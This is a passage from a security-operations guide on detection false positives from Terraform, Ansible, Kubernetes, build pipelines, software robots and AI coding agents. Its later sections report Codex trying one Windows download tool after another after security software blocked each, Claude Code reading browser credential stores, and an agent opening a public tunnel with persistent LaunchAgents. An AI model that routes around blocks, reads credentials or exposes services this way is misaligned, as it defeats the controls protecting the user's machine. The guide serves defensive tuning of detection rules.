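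Counting how many different rules fired on the same machine or address within an hour worked better, averaging 0.87. A weighted combination of five criteria, tested each time on a set not used to choose the weights, reached 0.92. Both results support the idea behind fusion, that several kinds of evidence about one machine mean more than many alerts of one kind, but they don't guarantee a manageable queue. At 0.92, the average true alert ranks behind 8% of the false ones, or 32 out of 400, so a SOC that can review only ten alerts would stop before reaching it.

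### A larger company and a real log

Canale also multiplied the company's people and traffic by ten. False positives from signatures rose from about 4,600 to 65,000 a day. Those from rarity-weighted fusion rose only from 31 to 34 a day, because it automatically gives less weight to rules that fire more often.

Recall can fall as a company grows, even if the number of alerts stays steady. Canale reports recall at the larger size for a related method, which sends the most severe signals straight to analysts, fuses the rest and uses exceptions for known harmless activity. With a limit of ten false positives a day, its recall fell from 62% to 32%, because each attack had to outrank about ten times as much legitimate activity. A company that grew tenfold would probably hire more analysts and could review more false positives, so the comparison understates the recall it could reach. It still shows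 that a SOC can't keep both its false-positive limit and its recall fixed as the amount of automation grows.

The results on real data were much worse. Los Alamos National Laboratory (LANL) has published 1.05 billion login records covering 58 days, during which a red team (testers who play the attackers) was active on the network. Rarity-weighted fusion raised three alerts a day on these records and found none of the 169 red-team cases. The main clue was a user logging in to a machine for the first time. That signal fired 32,000 times a day because legitimate users often did the same, so the formula divided each score by about 3,200.

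Only one version detected anything, even with a limit as high as 100 false positives a day. It used an extra signal from a neural network that had learned which machines people normally connect to. It raised one true alert, covering 19 of the 169 cases, with 7.5 false positives a day. Fusion needs signals from different systems, and the LANL data contains only logins. A company that collects little besides logins should expect a result closer to this one than to 49%.

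The simulated company has nearly ideal logging. Every system keeps records, and the identifiers that connect a laptop to its owner or a task to its service are all there unless Canale removed them for a test. He is the only author and wrote both the attacks and the rules for catching them. About 35 attacks a day hit the 200 employees, which is why 62% of the alerts from rarity-weighted fusion were true. If there were one intrusion every 100 days, with ten false positives a day and a recall of 49%, analysts would open about 2,000 false alerts for each intrusion they found.

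### Replaying the rule on past logs

Before switching a rule on, a team can run it on stored logs to see how it would behave in their network. The test should use the same grouping, time window and threshold as the live rule, and should merge repeated alerts about the same burst of activity. Sixty days of logs is a reasonable period because it includes two month-ends and usually several software releases and rounds of security updates, when automation is busiest.

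The team should look at the worst days as well as the average. Suppose a rule raises two false positives on each of 29 days and 242 on the day the company updates its servers. It averages ten a day, but on the update day the SOC would have to leave most of the alerts unopened.

It also helps to choose the threshold on one part of the logs and test it on another. Canale did this with rarity-weighted fusion, choosing a threshold on three simulated periods and applying it unchanged to the other seven. False positives averaged 8.7 a day, but two of the seven periods exceeded ten. Recall was 44%, compared with 48% when he picked the best threshold for each period afterwards. A real company will probably see larger differences because it buys new tools and reorganizes its teams.

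Next, the team sorts the alerts by cause. For the invented breadth rule, the result might look like this:

| Cause | Identities involved | False positives a day |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment tool | 3 | 180 |
| Build pipelines | 12 | 120 |
| Vulnerability scanner | 1 | 60 |
| Nightly backups | 2 | 25 |
| Unknown | 9 | 15 |

The same 18 identities cause 385 of the 400 alerts every day, so the 2% false-positive rate does not apply equally to every session. The team can deal with these identities individually, but suppressing all their alerts would also hide an intruder who stole one of them. Even with those alerts suppressed, the 15 unknown alerts would exceed the budget of ten.

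Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, in *99% False Positives*, interviewed security practitioners, who attributed most false positives to "benign triggers", another name for benign positives. Yang and colleagues, helped by two of the center's analysts who knew its network, found that benign triggers made up 49% of the alerts, failed attacks 27%, and alerts of unknown cause 24%.

Three causes produced most of the benign triggers: penetration tests by outside companies (2.7 million alerts), logging failures (2.6 million), and outside domain names that pointed to the center's own machines (1.4 million).

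Analysts need to investigate alerts of unknown cause before counting them as harmless, because old logs can contain an intrusion that nobody noticed. Yang and colleagues found 384 internal addresses that had triggered scanning alerts without an obvious explanation. Some belonged to legitimate scanners that other departments had set up without properly informing the SOC. Some alerts will remain hard to explain even with good records. In one of Canale's tests, only 16 of 32.7 false positives a day involved activity that he had labeled as resembling an attack.

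Recall is hard to estimate from past logs, because they rarely contain a known intrusion of the right kind. A team can stage attacks instead, as Uetz and colleagues did on a company's production servers. Six rules applied to 44 servers raised 15,060 alerts in less than six days, and the staged attack caused 1,866 of them. Uetz and colleagues also released CATS, an open-source tool that re-ranks recorded alerts, so a team can compare scoring methods on its own data.

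Staged attacks are expensive, and a small number of them gives only a rough estimate of a rule's recall. If a rule catches nine out of ten, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to almost 100%. That interval also assumes that real intruders behave like the staged ones.

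## Identifying deployment tools, build pipelines and software robots behind the alerts

Replaying a rule on past logs gives a detection team a list of the identities that raise most of the rule's alerts. The team then has to find out which program uses each identity and whether somebody authorized what the program did. Security logs alone seldom show this. The proof is usually in the automation's own records, such as a pipeline's run history or a software robot's work queue, which an analyst matches to the security logs by time, identity and target.

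The attack technique names in this section come from ATT&CK, a public catalog maintained by the nonprofit MITRE. Many published detection rules are tagged with these names.

### Infrastructure automation: Terraform

HashiCorp's Terraform creates and changes cloud resources, such as servers and storage buckets, to match a written description. A run starts when an engineer types a command or when a code change triggers a pipeline. Terraform uses whatever credentials it receives, so its actions may appear in the log under the engineer's account or the pipeline's role.

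Before Terraform changes anything, it reads the current state of every object it already manages, compares the results with its configuration and proposes changes, according to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*. The reading step, called a refresh, produces a burst of read-only requests. An intruder exploring the account would make similar requests, which Elastic tags as Cloud Infrastructure Discovery and Cloud Storage Object Discovery in its bucket rule.

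The size of the burst depends on the number of resources, the number of requests each one needs and how many resources Terraform handles at once. HashiCorp's *Dependency Graph* explains that Terraform works on up to ten resources at a time by default, starting each one as soon as the resources it depends on are finished. HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* puts the round trip for each resource at "hundreds of milliseconds". The number of requests varies by resource type. HashiCorp's *Terraform AWS Provider 4.0 Refactors S3 Bucket Resource* says the resource for a single bucket had come to handle "a multitude of API calls".

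Suppose a company manages 400 resources, each needs three requests on average, and each request takes 0.3 seconds. If dependencies cause no delays, one refresh works out as follows:

requests = 400 × 3 = 1,200

duration = 400 × 3 × 0.3 seconds ÷ 10 = 36 seconds

That is 33 requests a second, more than 700 times the average pace of the Hugging Face intrusion. An engineer who plans a change, corrects a mistake, plans again and applies the result triggers three refreshes, or 3,600 requests in a few minutes. Applying the saved second plan would avoid the third refresh and reduce the total to 2,400.

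Suppose 40 of the resources are buckets, and for each bucket Terraform makes at least one successful request of the kind Elastic's bucket rule counts. The rule fires at 16 buckets in ten seconds. The table also includes an invented speed rule that fires at 300 requests in a minute, and shows what happens if an engineer uses the "parallelism" option to make Terraform handle one resource at a time.

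| Rule | Ten resources at a time | One resource at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Speed rule, 300 requests a minute | 1,200 in 36 seconds: alert | 200 a minute: no alert |
| Bucket rule, if Terraform reads all the buckets together | 20 to 40 in one block: alert | About 11: no alert |
| Bucket rule, if the buckets are spread evenly over the run | About 11: no alert | 1 or 2: no alert |

The same company, with the same resources, can trigger both rules, one or neither. An intruder's script could slow down in the same way. The speed rule would also miss an intrusion at the average Hugging Face pace.

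Elastic's AWS discovery rule counts only requests from Amazon's command-line tool. Terraform normally contacts AWS through its own plug-in, so an alert during a Terraform deployment is more likely to come from a script that the pipeline runs before or after Terraform than from Terraform itself.

Larger companies don't necessarily produce larger bursts. HashiCorp says that querying every resource is too slow for large companies, so many of them turn off Terraform's refresh or limit it to a few resources. An engineer who removes those restrictions can suddenly raise the number of requests from a few dozen to thousands, even if the company's infrastructure hasn't changed.

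Terraform also makes it harder to find intruders by counting failed requests. HashiCorp's *AWS S3 Bucket Policy not found* shows a request for a bucket's policy failing because the bucket has none. Okta, whose software manages employees' sign-ins, warns that Terraform refreshes can exceed its request limits. Okta then refuses further requests, which can also delay people's sign-ins. A rule that counts failures should therefore count denied permissions separately from missing objects and exceeded limits.

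According to Okta, if Terraform creates a policy without assigning it to a group, Okta assigns it to everyone. Terraform removes the assignment on its next run, Okta restores it, and the cycle repeats. The cause is an incomplete configuration file, but an analyst could easily mistake the loop for the work of an AI agent, because repeating an action that has already succeeded is one of the traits that Elastic associates with agents.

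The best proof of authorization is an approved code change followed by a matching pipeline run. But some Terraform plans have no approval to match, because developers often run a plan to check a change before submitting it for review. If a developer does this on a laptop, there may be no pipeline record either, and the analyst has to ask the developer. A saved plan file shows exactly what Terraform intended to change. HashiCorp warns that the file stores any sensitive data in readable form, so a SOC that collects these files as evidence has to protect them like passwords.

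### Infrastructure automation: Ansible and Kubernetes

Ansible configures existing machines. An engineer, a schedule or a pipeline starts it on a control machine. From there, it typically uses a shared service account to log in to each server over SSH, the usual protocol for remote administration. The servers' logs show one account logging in from one address and running commands on many hosts. ATT&CK lists that pattern as Remote Services, a form of lateral movement.

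Ansible's *Controlling playbook execution* says that the tool runs each task on all hosts before starting the next, and handles five hosts at once by default. Red Hat, which develops Ansible, suggests that companies with many machines and a powerful control machine could raise that number to 50 or 100.

The configuration tool in the earlier example ran ten tasks on 200 servers in ten minutes, handling 20 servers at a time, so each task took six seconds on each server. The same work would take 40 minutes at Ansible's default of five servers at a time and two minutes at 100.

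The lower setting, five servers at a time, would do little to prevent a breadth alert. The first task would still reach all 200 servers within four minutes, so a rule with a ten-minute window would count them all. An administrator can reduce the count more by having Ansible finish every task on one batch of servers before starting the next. With batches of five that each take a minute, the rule counts only about 50 hosts in ten minutes.

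To confirm a run, an analyst compares the hosts in the alert with the control machine's job log and the list of servers the change was supposed to cover. The log has to be stored elsewhere, because an intruder who controls that machine could edit it.

Kubernetes controllers run constantly rather than being started for a particular job. They compare the cluster's actual state with the state people have requested and correct any differences. According to Kubernetes' *kube-controller-manager* reference, they process up to five deployments, two daemon sets (programs that run on every machine or a chosen group of them) and five scheduled jobs at once by default.

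These small numbers do not limit the number of requests as much. Huawei Cloud, which sells a managed version of Kubernetes, sets the controllers' default maximum sustained rate at 100 requests a second, or 200 in clusters with at least 1,000 machines. Normal traffic may be lower, but at 100 requests a second a controller could pass the invented speed rule's threshold in three seconds.

A controller's account is easy to recognize, but it is weak evidence of who requested the work. If an intruder creates a scheduled job, a technique listed in ATT&CK as Container Orchestration Job, the controller starts the job's programs and appears in the audit log as the actor for that step. The analyst has to find the earlier entry that shows who created the job, then look for an approved change to the cluster's configuration.

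### Build pipelines

A CI/CD pipeline usually starts when a developer submits code, when somebody asks to merge a change, or at a scheduled time. Its jobs run on machines called runners. Many companies create a new runner for each job and delete it afterwards, which prevents one build from contaminating the next. In the security logs, these runners appear as a stream of new computers that disappear within minutes.

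A typical pipeline job downloads packages, runs code from them, reads passwords or keys, and deploys the result with a cloud role or a stored key. An analyst can mistake the downloads for Ingress Tool Transfer, ATT&CK's name for an attacker bringing tools into a network. The deployment often includes a Terraform run, which produces the burst of activity already described.

Rules that fire on something new are particularly ill-suited to this design. Elastic's *AWS IAM Long-Term Access Key First Seen from Source IP* (2026) fires when a long-term access key is used successfully from an IP address for the first time within a chosen lookback period. Elastic warns that automation on new build hosts can cause false positives and suggests a longer lookback period or exceptions for known networks.

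Whether a longer history helps depends on how many addresses the runners can have. Suppose a pipeline runs n jobs a day with the same key, each runner receives one of M addresses at random, and the rule remembers H days. An address is new if none of the previous n × H jobs used it, so:

expected alerts a day ≈ n × (1 − 1/M)^(n × H)

For 200 jobs a day, the results are:

| Possible addresses | Alerts a day with 10 days of history | Alerts a day with 60 days of history |
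|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27 | Almost none |
| 65,536 | 194 | 167 |

The longer history solves the problem with 1,000 addresses, but with 65,536 the rule still fires on most jobs after two months, and this one pipeline exceeds the example SOC's budget of ten false positives many times over. Sending all the runners' traffic through one fixed address would stop the alerts, but it would also make an intruder who used the key from a runner look the same as any other build.

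The rule ignores temporary credentials, so a pipeline that uses them will not trigger it. Temporary credentials are also safer because they expire. But the rule will not detect an intruder who copies one from a runner and uses it elsewhere before it expires.

Reading secrets can also cause false positives. Jones's *First Time Seen AWS Secret Value Accessed in Secrets Manager* detects the first time an identity retrieves a secret from AWS's password store, a technique ATT&CK calls Cloud Secrets Management Stores. If the logs treat each session name as a separate identity, a pipeline that names its sessions after the build number looks like a new identity with every build. Jones recommends exceptions that match both the client program and its IP address. That works for a server with a fixed address, but not for a runner whose address changes with each job.

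Elastic's *AWS Secrets Manager Rapid Secrets Retrieval* rule fires when one identity reads 20 or more different secrets in a short time, even if that behavior isn't new. A release that updates 25 services and reads one secret for each would trigger it.

First-seen rules are noisy even without pipelines. *Hopper* (2021) removed routine automation from login records at the storage company Dropbox and found that a rule flagging logins along routes with no recent history would still have raised more than 1,600 alerts a month. The causes included employees on call, new staff and people returning from long vacations. These events are irregular, whereas a pipeline with short-lived runners creates new names and addresses as part of its normal operation.

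To prove that a job was authorized, the analyst needs the pipeline's history. GitHub (2021) added pipeline runs to the audit log for customers on its Enterprise plan. The log shows when a run was created, completed, deleted or rerun, and which secrets GitHub provided to the runner for each job. At first, the most useful records, including the list of secrets, were available only through the API, not on the log's web page.

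The list covers secrets that GitHub passes to the job, so a key that the job later fetches from AWS appears only in the AWS log. The simplest way to trace AWS requests back to a run is to include the run's number in the session name, which the AWS log records with each request.

A company can also require approval for certain jobs. On GitHub, it can require a reviewer to approve a job before the job can read the secrets of a protected environment, such as the live service. The record shows who approved the job, but not whether every command in it was harmless. A compromised pipeline would leave the same records.

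### Software robots

A typical RPA robot copies invoice details from email into an accounting program. It runs on a schedule, when work is queued, or when an employee starts it. Companies often give a robot an account like an employee's, sometimes because the application offers no other kind. The logs show a normal sign-in followed by many page views or record lookups. If an intruder did the same with a stolen password, the activity would match the ATT&CK techniques Valid Accounts and Automated Collection.

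Some software robots work slowly. A robot that checks 1,200 invoices overnight, spending 20 seconds on each, would finish in six hours and 40 minutes, almost the same pace as the Hugging Face intrusion. A speed rule designed for cloud scripts would not flag it. A person in the same job might open 150 records a day, and a rule that fires when an employee opens more than 500 would flag the robot every night.

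Rules that measure whether a person is behaving normally have the same problem. Pandey, Singh and Pathak (2026), in *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation*, score AWS sessions by adding up eight weighted signs of risk. At a score of 50 out of 100, the user must pass another identity check, and at 80 the system restricts the session.

Suppose a company moves a software robot to a new virtual machine and gives it extra night work at the end of the quarter. Its unusual hours add 18 points, its faster requests 17, the unregistered machine 14 and its longer session 8. If all four count in full, the total is 57. The robot then has to provide a second proof of identity, and the night's work stops unless somebody has set the robot up to do so.

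The scheme was designed around people. Pandey and colleagues tested it on 8,500 synthetic records that represented administrators, developers, employees and viewers, with no role for a software robot or a pipeline, so the reported precision of 94.4% is weak evidence of how often the scheme would challenge legitimate automation.

Rules meant to catch programs can also miss robots. Elastic's bucket rule ignores sessions that began in the AWS web console. Elastic's *First Time Seen AWS Secret Value Accessed in Secrets Manager*, which shares its title with the rule by Jones but has a different query, excludes Chrome, Firefox and other browsers. Under both rules, a robot that operates a browser passes as a person, as does an AI agent that an intruder has given a browser.

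Regular timing suggests that a program controls an account, but it doesn't show that the program is authorized. Yang and colleagues tested the intervals between connections from attackers' addresses that had connected at least five times. About two thirds of these addresses connected regularly enough to suggest automated attacks.

The most important record is the robot's work queue, which should list each item, the robot that handled it, and the start and end times. An analyst can compare this list with the application's log item by item, a more exact check than most other kinds of automation allow. If the queue held 1,200 invoices and the account opened 1,240, the analyst needs to explain the extra 40, even though the total is only 3% above normal.

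When an employee starts a robot that uses a shared account, the log should identify both the employee and the account. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) describes this arrangement for AI programs that use company tools. A gateway checks that the person may use the service account before attaching the account's credential, and it records the two identities together. Without that check, an employee could use the robot to reach data they have no permission to see.

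### How much activity comes from machines

Estimates of the number of machine identities per human identity vary widely. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) collects several industry reports. The security company Entro found 144 in the first half of 2025, up from 92 a year earlier, while the research firm ESG found 20. *The Human-Machine Identity Blur* (2025) gives a ratio of 43 to 1, based on 250,000 machine identities and 5,800 human ones in an average enterprise.

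For a company with 1,000 human identities, these ratios imply between 20,000 and 144,000 machine identities. The reports may cover different kinds of companies, and some may count every key and certificate while others count only accounts. The ratios also don't measure activity, because one key may make a million requests a day while another has been idle for years.

The login records in *Hopper* are more useful because they show what the identities did. They cover 634 accounts and 2,327 machines over 15 months. *Hopper* removes entries that Windows creates without anyone gaining real access to a machine, which leaves about 19.5 million logins. Around 30 automated links account for more than 16 million of them, or roughly 82%.

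Each link was a combination of source machine, destination machine and account. To find candidates, the researchers looked for links that met these conditions:

- The link appeared more often than once an hour on average over the whole period.
- It appeared on at least half of the days.
- The account name did not belong to an employee.

Dropbox's security team then reviewed the list and found that most of the links carried routine work, such as copying files between servers or synchronizing code, under accounts with very limited permissions.

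A team building an inventory could investigate 30 links by hand, but the method finds only stable automation. A runner that gets a new hostname for each job creates a new link each time, so no single link becomes frequent enough to qualify. A robot that uses an employee's account fails the last condition. The 82% is also not a reliable estimate for a company today, because the figures date from 2019 and 2020 and leave out the separate machines that hold customers' data.

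In the alerts that Yang and colleagues sorted, scheduled internal scans caused 194,518 of about 7.06 million benign triggers, or 2.8%. Services with agreed exceptions, including some that set up machines and move large amounts of data, caused 260. These were network alerts at a research center, and a company that relies on rules that flag rapid cloud activity would probably see far more alerts from its deployment tools. Even so, the contrast with Dropbox suggests that automation can produce most of the activity on a network but only a small share of the alerts.

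For each identity, a useful inventory should list the account name, its owner, the program that uses it, the machines it runs on and where its run records are kept. The location of the run records is easy to forget, but it is what an analyst needs when an alert arrives at night. The table gives a starting point.

| Source | What it triggers | Distinguishing record | Stability of the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
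| Terraform | Speed rules and breadth rules on cloud resources | Code change and matching pipeline run | Mostly the same resources each time, but the pace changes with the options and the number of resources |
| Ansible | Breadth rules on hosts | Job log and the planned list of servers | Stable hosts and account; duration depends on how many servers it handles at once |
| Kubernetes controllers | Speed rules and rules on cluster resources | Log entry showing who requested the change | Stable accounts; volume rises and falls with changes to the cluster |
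| Build pipelines | First-seen rules and rules on secrets | Run history, linked by a run number in the session name | Steps repeat, but hostnames, addresses and packages change |
| RPA robots | Rules on working hours and records opened per person | Work queue, compared item by item | Very stable until the schedule or the application changes |

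## Recognizing coding agents that behave like intruders

Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor, are AI programs that write code and run commands on a developer's machine or in a pipeline. An analyst can match a Terraform run to a code change, or a software robot to its work queue, but a coding agent on a laptop usually has no plan to compare its commands with. When a developer asks it to fix a failing build, a language model chooses each command after seeing the result of the last one. The same request may produce different commands the next day.

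The agent also has wide access. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* reports that Codex runs with its user's permissions by default. Unless the company separates the agent's activity from the developer's, the logs show the agent's commands under the developer's account.

Counting refused requests can help distinguish an intruder from a deployment script, but it is less useful for telling an intruder from a coding agent, because a coding agent tries another command when one fails.

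### What Sophos's software blocked in one week

*When AI agents look like attackers*, by the security company Sophos, examines seven days of telemetry from customers' Windows computers in June 2026. It groups the rules that fired on coding agents' activity by ATT&CK tactic, the goal an attacker would have. It counts unique machines, so a laptop where an agent triggers the same rule 50 times counts once. Blocking rules stop an action, while silent rules only record it.

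| Tactic | Share of blocking-rule hits | Share of silent-rule hits |
|---|---|---|
| Credential access (obtaining passwords or keys) | 56.2% | Under 10% |
| Execution (running code) | 28.8% | 11.1% |
| Evasion (avoiding detection) | 4.1% or less | 38.5% |
| Command and control (contact with an attacker's server) | 4.1% or less | 34.0% |

The silent rules probably reflect an agent's routine activity better than the blocking rules, which cover what Sophos considers dangerous enough to stop. That routine activity is mostly network calls and new processes.

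Sophos gives no absolute counts, and the sample may be tiny. Four rules made up the credential-access hits, with shares of 42.6%, 36.2%, 12.8% and 8.5%. A total of only 47 hits, split 20, 17, 6 and 4, would produce these percentages. Larger totals could too, but the figures are too uncertain for fine comparisons. Sophos also doesn't say how many machines ran coding agents, so nobody can calculate how often an agent sets off a blocking rule.

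The most common credential rule fires when a program uses a Windows function, the Data Protection API, to decrypt credentials stored by a browser. Some of these alerts came from GStack, a set of add-on skills for coding agents. When Claude Code used GStack's browsing skill, the skill started a chain of programs ending in PowerShell, the Windows command shell, which decrypted the browser data. Sophos considers this almost certainly harmless browser automation, but thinks the alert was justified because a password thief would use the same function.

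In another case, Claude Code closed the running browser, started a Python script that read the browser's credential store, and listed the entries in Windows Credential Manager. Sophos says the last command alone would get one of its analysts on a call. Sophos does not report what the developer had asked the agent to do.

At 06:47:35, Codex tried to download the Python installer from python.org, the official site, using certutil, a Windows tool for managing certificates that can also download files. Sophos's software blocked the command. One second later Codex tried again with a different output path, and the software blocked that too. About ten minutes later Codex tried several more variations, then switched within three seconds to bitsadmin, another Windows tool, which a different rule blocked. Attackers often use both tools because Windows already includes them.

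Sophos notes that switching tools after a block used to distinguish a live attacker from a simple script. Codex ran only a handful of commands in ten minutes, so the sequence would not trigger most rules that flag rapid commands.

Codex could trigger a rule that combines different kinds of evidence, the approach that worked well for Uetz and colleagues. *Elastic Defend Alerts from GenAI Utility or Descendant* (Elastic, 2026) is one such rule. It raises a critical alert when at least two different detections have occurred under the same AI tool in the previous nine minutes. If Elastic's software had one detection for certutil downloads and another for bitsadmin downloads, Codex would have reached the threshold while fetching a harmless file. An agent that keeps trying new methods can trigger such rules because each method may set off a different detection.

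### Intezer's 73,000 alerts

*When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, the source of the 685% growth figure, is a study by Intezer, which sells software that investigates alerts automatically. Published in August 2026, it covers about 16.9 million alerts from many companies. About 73,000 of them, or 0.43%, were related to AI. Intezer sorted these by the activity behind them, and its percentages imply the following numbers:

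| Class | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Noise (legitimate activity) | 94.1% | 68,700 |
| Genuine risk, but no compromise | 5.8% | 4,200 |
| Real attack | 0.02% | 15 |

The real attacks were mainly phishing emails that used the names of AI companies. One cited a fake contract with Anthropic to support a payment request, and another invited the recipient to a fake workspace for Google's Gemini. Intezer found no compromise caused by a company's own agent.

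The 0.02% is therefore a poor estimate of how often an alert on a coding agent means an intrusion. It is even less useful for estimating AI-driven intrusions from outside, because an attacker can run the agent on a remote server, and the victim's alerts would then include no AI tool to mark them as AI-related.

Many of the false alerts came from rules that predate coding agents. The genuine installer for Anthropic's desktop program set off an alert titled "Ransomware Operations detected". In another case, Codex looked for a free network port on the developer's own machine and started a Python script there. This set off an alert for a possible reverse shell, a connection that gives an outsider a command line.

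The severity labels were no more reliable. One detection rule at one of Intezer's customers produced 55% of all AI alerts with a "critical" verdict. The rule fired on Expand.exe, a Windows tool that unpacks compressed files, because attackers use such tools when moving software between machines. The actual cause was a coding agent setting up a shell environment for a developer.

Intezer reports that in production its system rated 79.8% of the alerts benign, closed 81.7% automatically and sent 5.4%, or about 3,900, to human analysts. Since 94.1% of the alerts were noise, the system must have rated at least about 10,400 harmless alerts (14.3% of the total) as suspicious or malicious. It also automatically closed at least 1.9%, or about 1,400, without rating them benign, and Intezer doesn't say why.

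The growth figures don't quite agree either. A 685% rise between February and June means 7.85 times as many alerts, but the study's conclusion gives an 18-fold rise in six months. The two figures may cover different periods. A 685% rise in four months is about 67% a month, which would produce a 22-fold rise in six months. Intezer doesn't explain the difference. It also applies the 685% figure to the number of AI-related alerts in one place and to their share of all alerts in another.

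Both companies have a commercial interest in their findings. Sophos makes the software that raised its alerts and concludes that the protections work "exactly as designed", while Intezer sells a way to deal with too many alerts. The command lines they published leave little doubt that coding agents set off rules written for attackers. The percentages are less certain, because outsiders can't check how either company classified its data.

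The share of real attacks also depends on whether alerts or cases are counted. In a separate review, Sophos examined 86 cases from its managed detection service that were tagged for AI involvement. It confirmed 34 as real attacks. Another 25 were harmless developer tools, and 27 mentioned AI only incidentally. Real attacks therefore made up 40% of these cases, compared with Intezer's 0.02%, probably because most harmless alerts never become cases.

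### Agents that run without asking

A coding agent can be set to ask the developer before it runs a command, and a permission-bypass flag is a command-line option that turns these prompts off. In Claude Code the flag is "--dangerously-skip-permissions". According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, "--yolo" in Codex removes both the prompts and the sandbox, which limits the files and networks the agent can reach.

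Intezer calls these flags both the main risk in its data and the largest single source of false positives. In every sample it examined, a developer had started the agent for legitimate work, so alerts on those sessions were false positives. But the same agent would also run a malicious command hidden in a downloaded package without asking anyone, and Intezer cites a supply-chain attack that succeeded this way.

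One detection for ClickFix, a trick in which a web page persuades a visitor to paste a harmful command into their own computer, also fires on agents that developers start with "--yolo". Of its AI-related alerts, 37% were benign, compared with 77% to 99% for the noisiest detections.

Elastic's rule *GenAI CLI Started with Unsafe Permission Bypass* raises a medium-severity alert whenever a known coding agent starts with one of these flags. It checks only the command line, which causes errors that can be identified by comparing its query with the vendors' documentation.

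| How the agent starts | Elastic's rule | What the agent can do without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with "--dangerously-skip-permissions" | Alert | Almost anything |
| Codex with "--yolo" | Alert | Anything the user can do |
| Codex with "--sandbox read-only --ask-for-approval never" | Alert | Read files |
| Claude Code with "--allow-dangerously-skip-permissions" | Alert | Depends on whether the user later switches to bypass mode |
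| Claude Code with bypass mode in the user's settings file | No alert | Almost anything |

OpenAI suggests the read-only combination for pipelines, so a company that follows this advice would get an alert on every job. The settings file is the more serious gap, because a developer who chooses bypass mode there never types a flag. A SOC that searches only command lines would miss the agents that most consistently run without prompts.

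A session can run without approval prompts even if nobody used a bypass flag. According to Anthropic, recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in "auto mode", in which a second AI model reviews many of the actions that a person would otherwise approve. By default, this reviewer blocks downloading and running code, printing a live password or key, and opening a tunnel that exposes a local service to the internet. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, an interactive session goes back to asking the developer for approval.

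Anthropic warns that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety. Auto mode also allows some activity that credential rules may flag, such as reading the file that holds a project's keys and sending a key to the service it belongs to. A company that moves its developers from bypass mode to auto mode should expect fewer alarming commands, but still some.

Anthropic recommends bypass mode only for isolated environments, such as containers or virtual machines without internet access. Administrators can disable it on developers' machines through centrally managed settings.

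### A tunnel into a developer's laptop

Elastic describes a case from 23 July 2026 in which a coding agent did something worth an alert, although Elastic could not confirm an intruder. Claude Code was running on a developer's Mac, and the shells it had started did the following:

1. They repeatedly requested a login page at a temporary public web address until it responded.
2. They sent a username and password, then fetched figures labeled "spend" and "ads".
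3. They opened a Cloudflare tunnel. The laptop connects outward to Cloudflare, which publishes a web address, and anyone with the address can reach a program on the laptop without a change to the firewall.
4. They installed LaunchAgents, files that tell macOS to start programs automatically. One ran a check every 60 seconds to keep the service available.

The last step triggered a rule called *Persistence via GenAI Tool*, where persistence means keeping access after a restart. Elastic says the evidence could fit an attack, because malware might contact its server in a similar loop and attackers abuse the same free tunnel services. It says the evidence could also fit a developer who wanted to reach an advertising dashboard from elsewhere, and who would therefore publish it, log in to test it and keep it running.

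The session included the "--allow-dangerously-skip-permissions" flag, which makes bypass mode available without turning it on, so the flag alone doesn't show whether anybody approved the commands.

Elastic recommends keeping the alert in either case. Even if the activity is legitimate, a private dashboard is open to the internet, its password appears in the laptop's process records, and the tunnel will return after a restart. The developer may not know about any of this, so a call from the SOC would be useful.

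If only true intrusions count toward a rule's precision, this alert is a false positive, as are the 4,200 alerts that Intezer classed as genuine risks. A team that removes rules with low precision would lose these alerts. It can avoid this by recording exposures separately from harmless activity.

### Tuning, keeping and forbidding

Sophos and Intezer both recommend adjusting old rules that fire on routine agent work. Sophos adjusted a rule more than five years old that detected unusually formatted PowerShell commands. Attackers used the format to disguise their commands, and coding agents now produce similar formatting.

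The Hacker News and Sophos also recommend keeping some rules on regardless of who causes the activity. The Hacker News would keep those for credential access, arguing that decrypting browser passwords doesn't become safe because an agent does it. For downloads, it suggests narrowing the rules by the agent's process, its working folder or the site's reputation. Sophos, however, lists trying one built-in download tool after another as suspicious no matter who starts it.

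For the Codex download, a team could keep the block but lower the alert's priority when the file comes from a known publisher. It could also give agents an approved way to install Python, which would remove the reason to try certutil. The table sorts the main examples in this way.

| Example | Detection rule | Company policy |
|---|---|---|
| Signed installer flagged as ransomware | Tune | None needed |
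| Expand.exe during setup of a shell | Tune | None needed |
| Script on a local port flagged as a reverse shell | Tune | None needed |
| Download with certutil, then bitsadmin | Keep the block, lower the priority for known publishers | Provide an approved installation method |
| Decrypting browser credentials | Keep | Forbid, and give agents a separate browser profile |
| Starting a program automatically at login | Keep | Require the developer's approval |
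| Public tunnel to a laptop | Keep | Forbid without the security team's approval |
| Permission-bypass flag | Keep at medium severity | Forbid outside isolated environments |

Keeping a rule that coding agents trigger means accepting more false positives. Suppose a browser-credential rule used to raise two alerts a month, one of them for a real theft. If coding agents add 38 harmless alerts a month, precision falls from 50% to 2.5%. Suppressing all alerts for activity under a coding agent would restore the 50%, but it would also hide a thief who used the agent. Griggs reports in *Commanding attention* that attackers already abuse tools such as Claude Code to steal credentials, so exceptions based only on a process name are risky.

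Forbidding the behavior addresses the cause of the same 38 alerts. If agents use a separate browser profile with no saved passwords, most of them have no reason to decrypt the developer's saved passwords. Any remaining alert comes from either a policy breach or a theft, and the SOC should look at both.

### Separating the agent's activity from the developer's

Policies for agents are easier to enforce when logs distinguish the agent from its user. Huntress's *Codex Red* describes an investigation that was harder without that distinction. At least two attackers were active on a Linux system while a developer used Codex to try to remove them. Huntress's analysts had to work out who was responsible for what, and the developer's use of Codex complicated their initial triage.

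Codex offers a partial solution on Windows. Wiesen explains that its stronger sandbox runs the agent's commands under one of two dedicated local accounts. The firewall blocks internet access for one account and allows it for the other. An analyst who sees a command under either account knows that it came through Codex's sandbox, not from the developer typing in an ordinary shell.

This works only if the sandbox is in use, and a developer can remove it by starting Codex with "--yolo". OpenAI's *Windows* adds that the stronger version of the sandbox needs an administrator's approval and that some companies' security policies prevent it from creating accounts. Codex can then fall back on a weaker sandbox that uses restricted rights derived from the developer's own account. Companies with the strictest laptop controls may therefore get the least informative logs.

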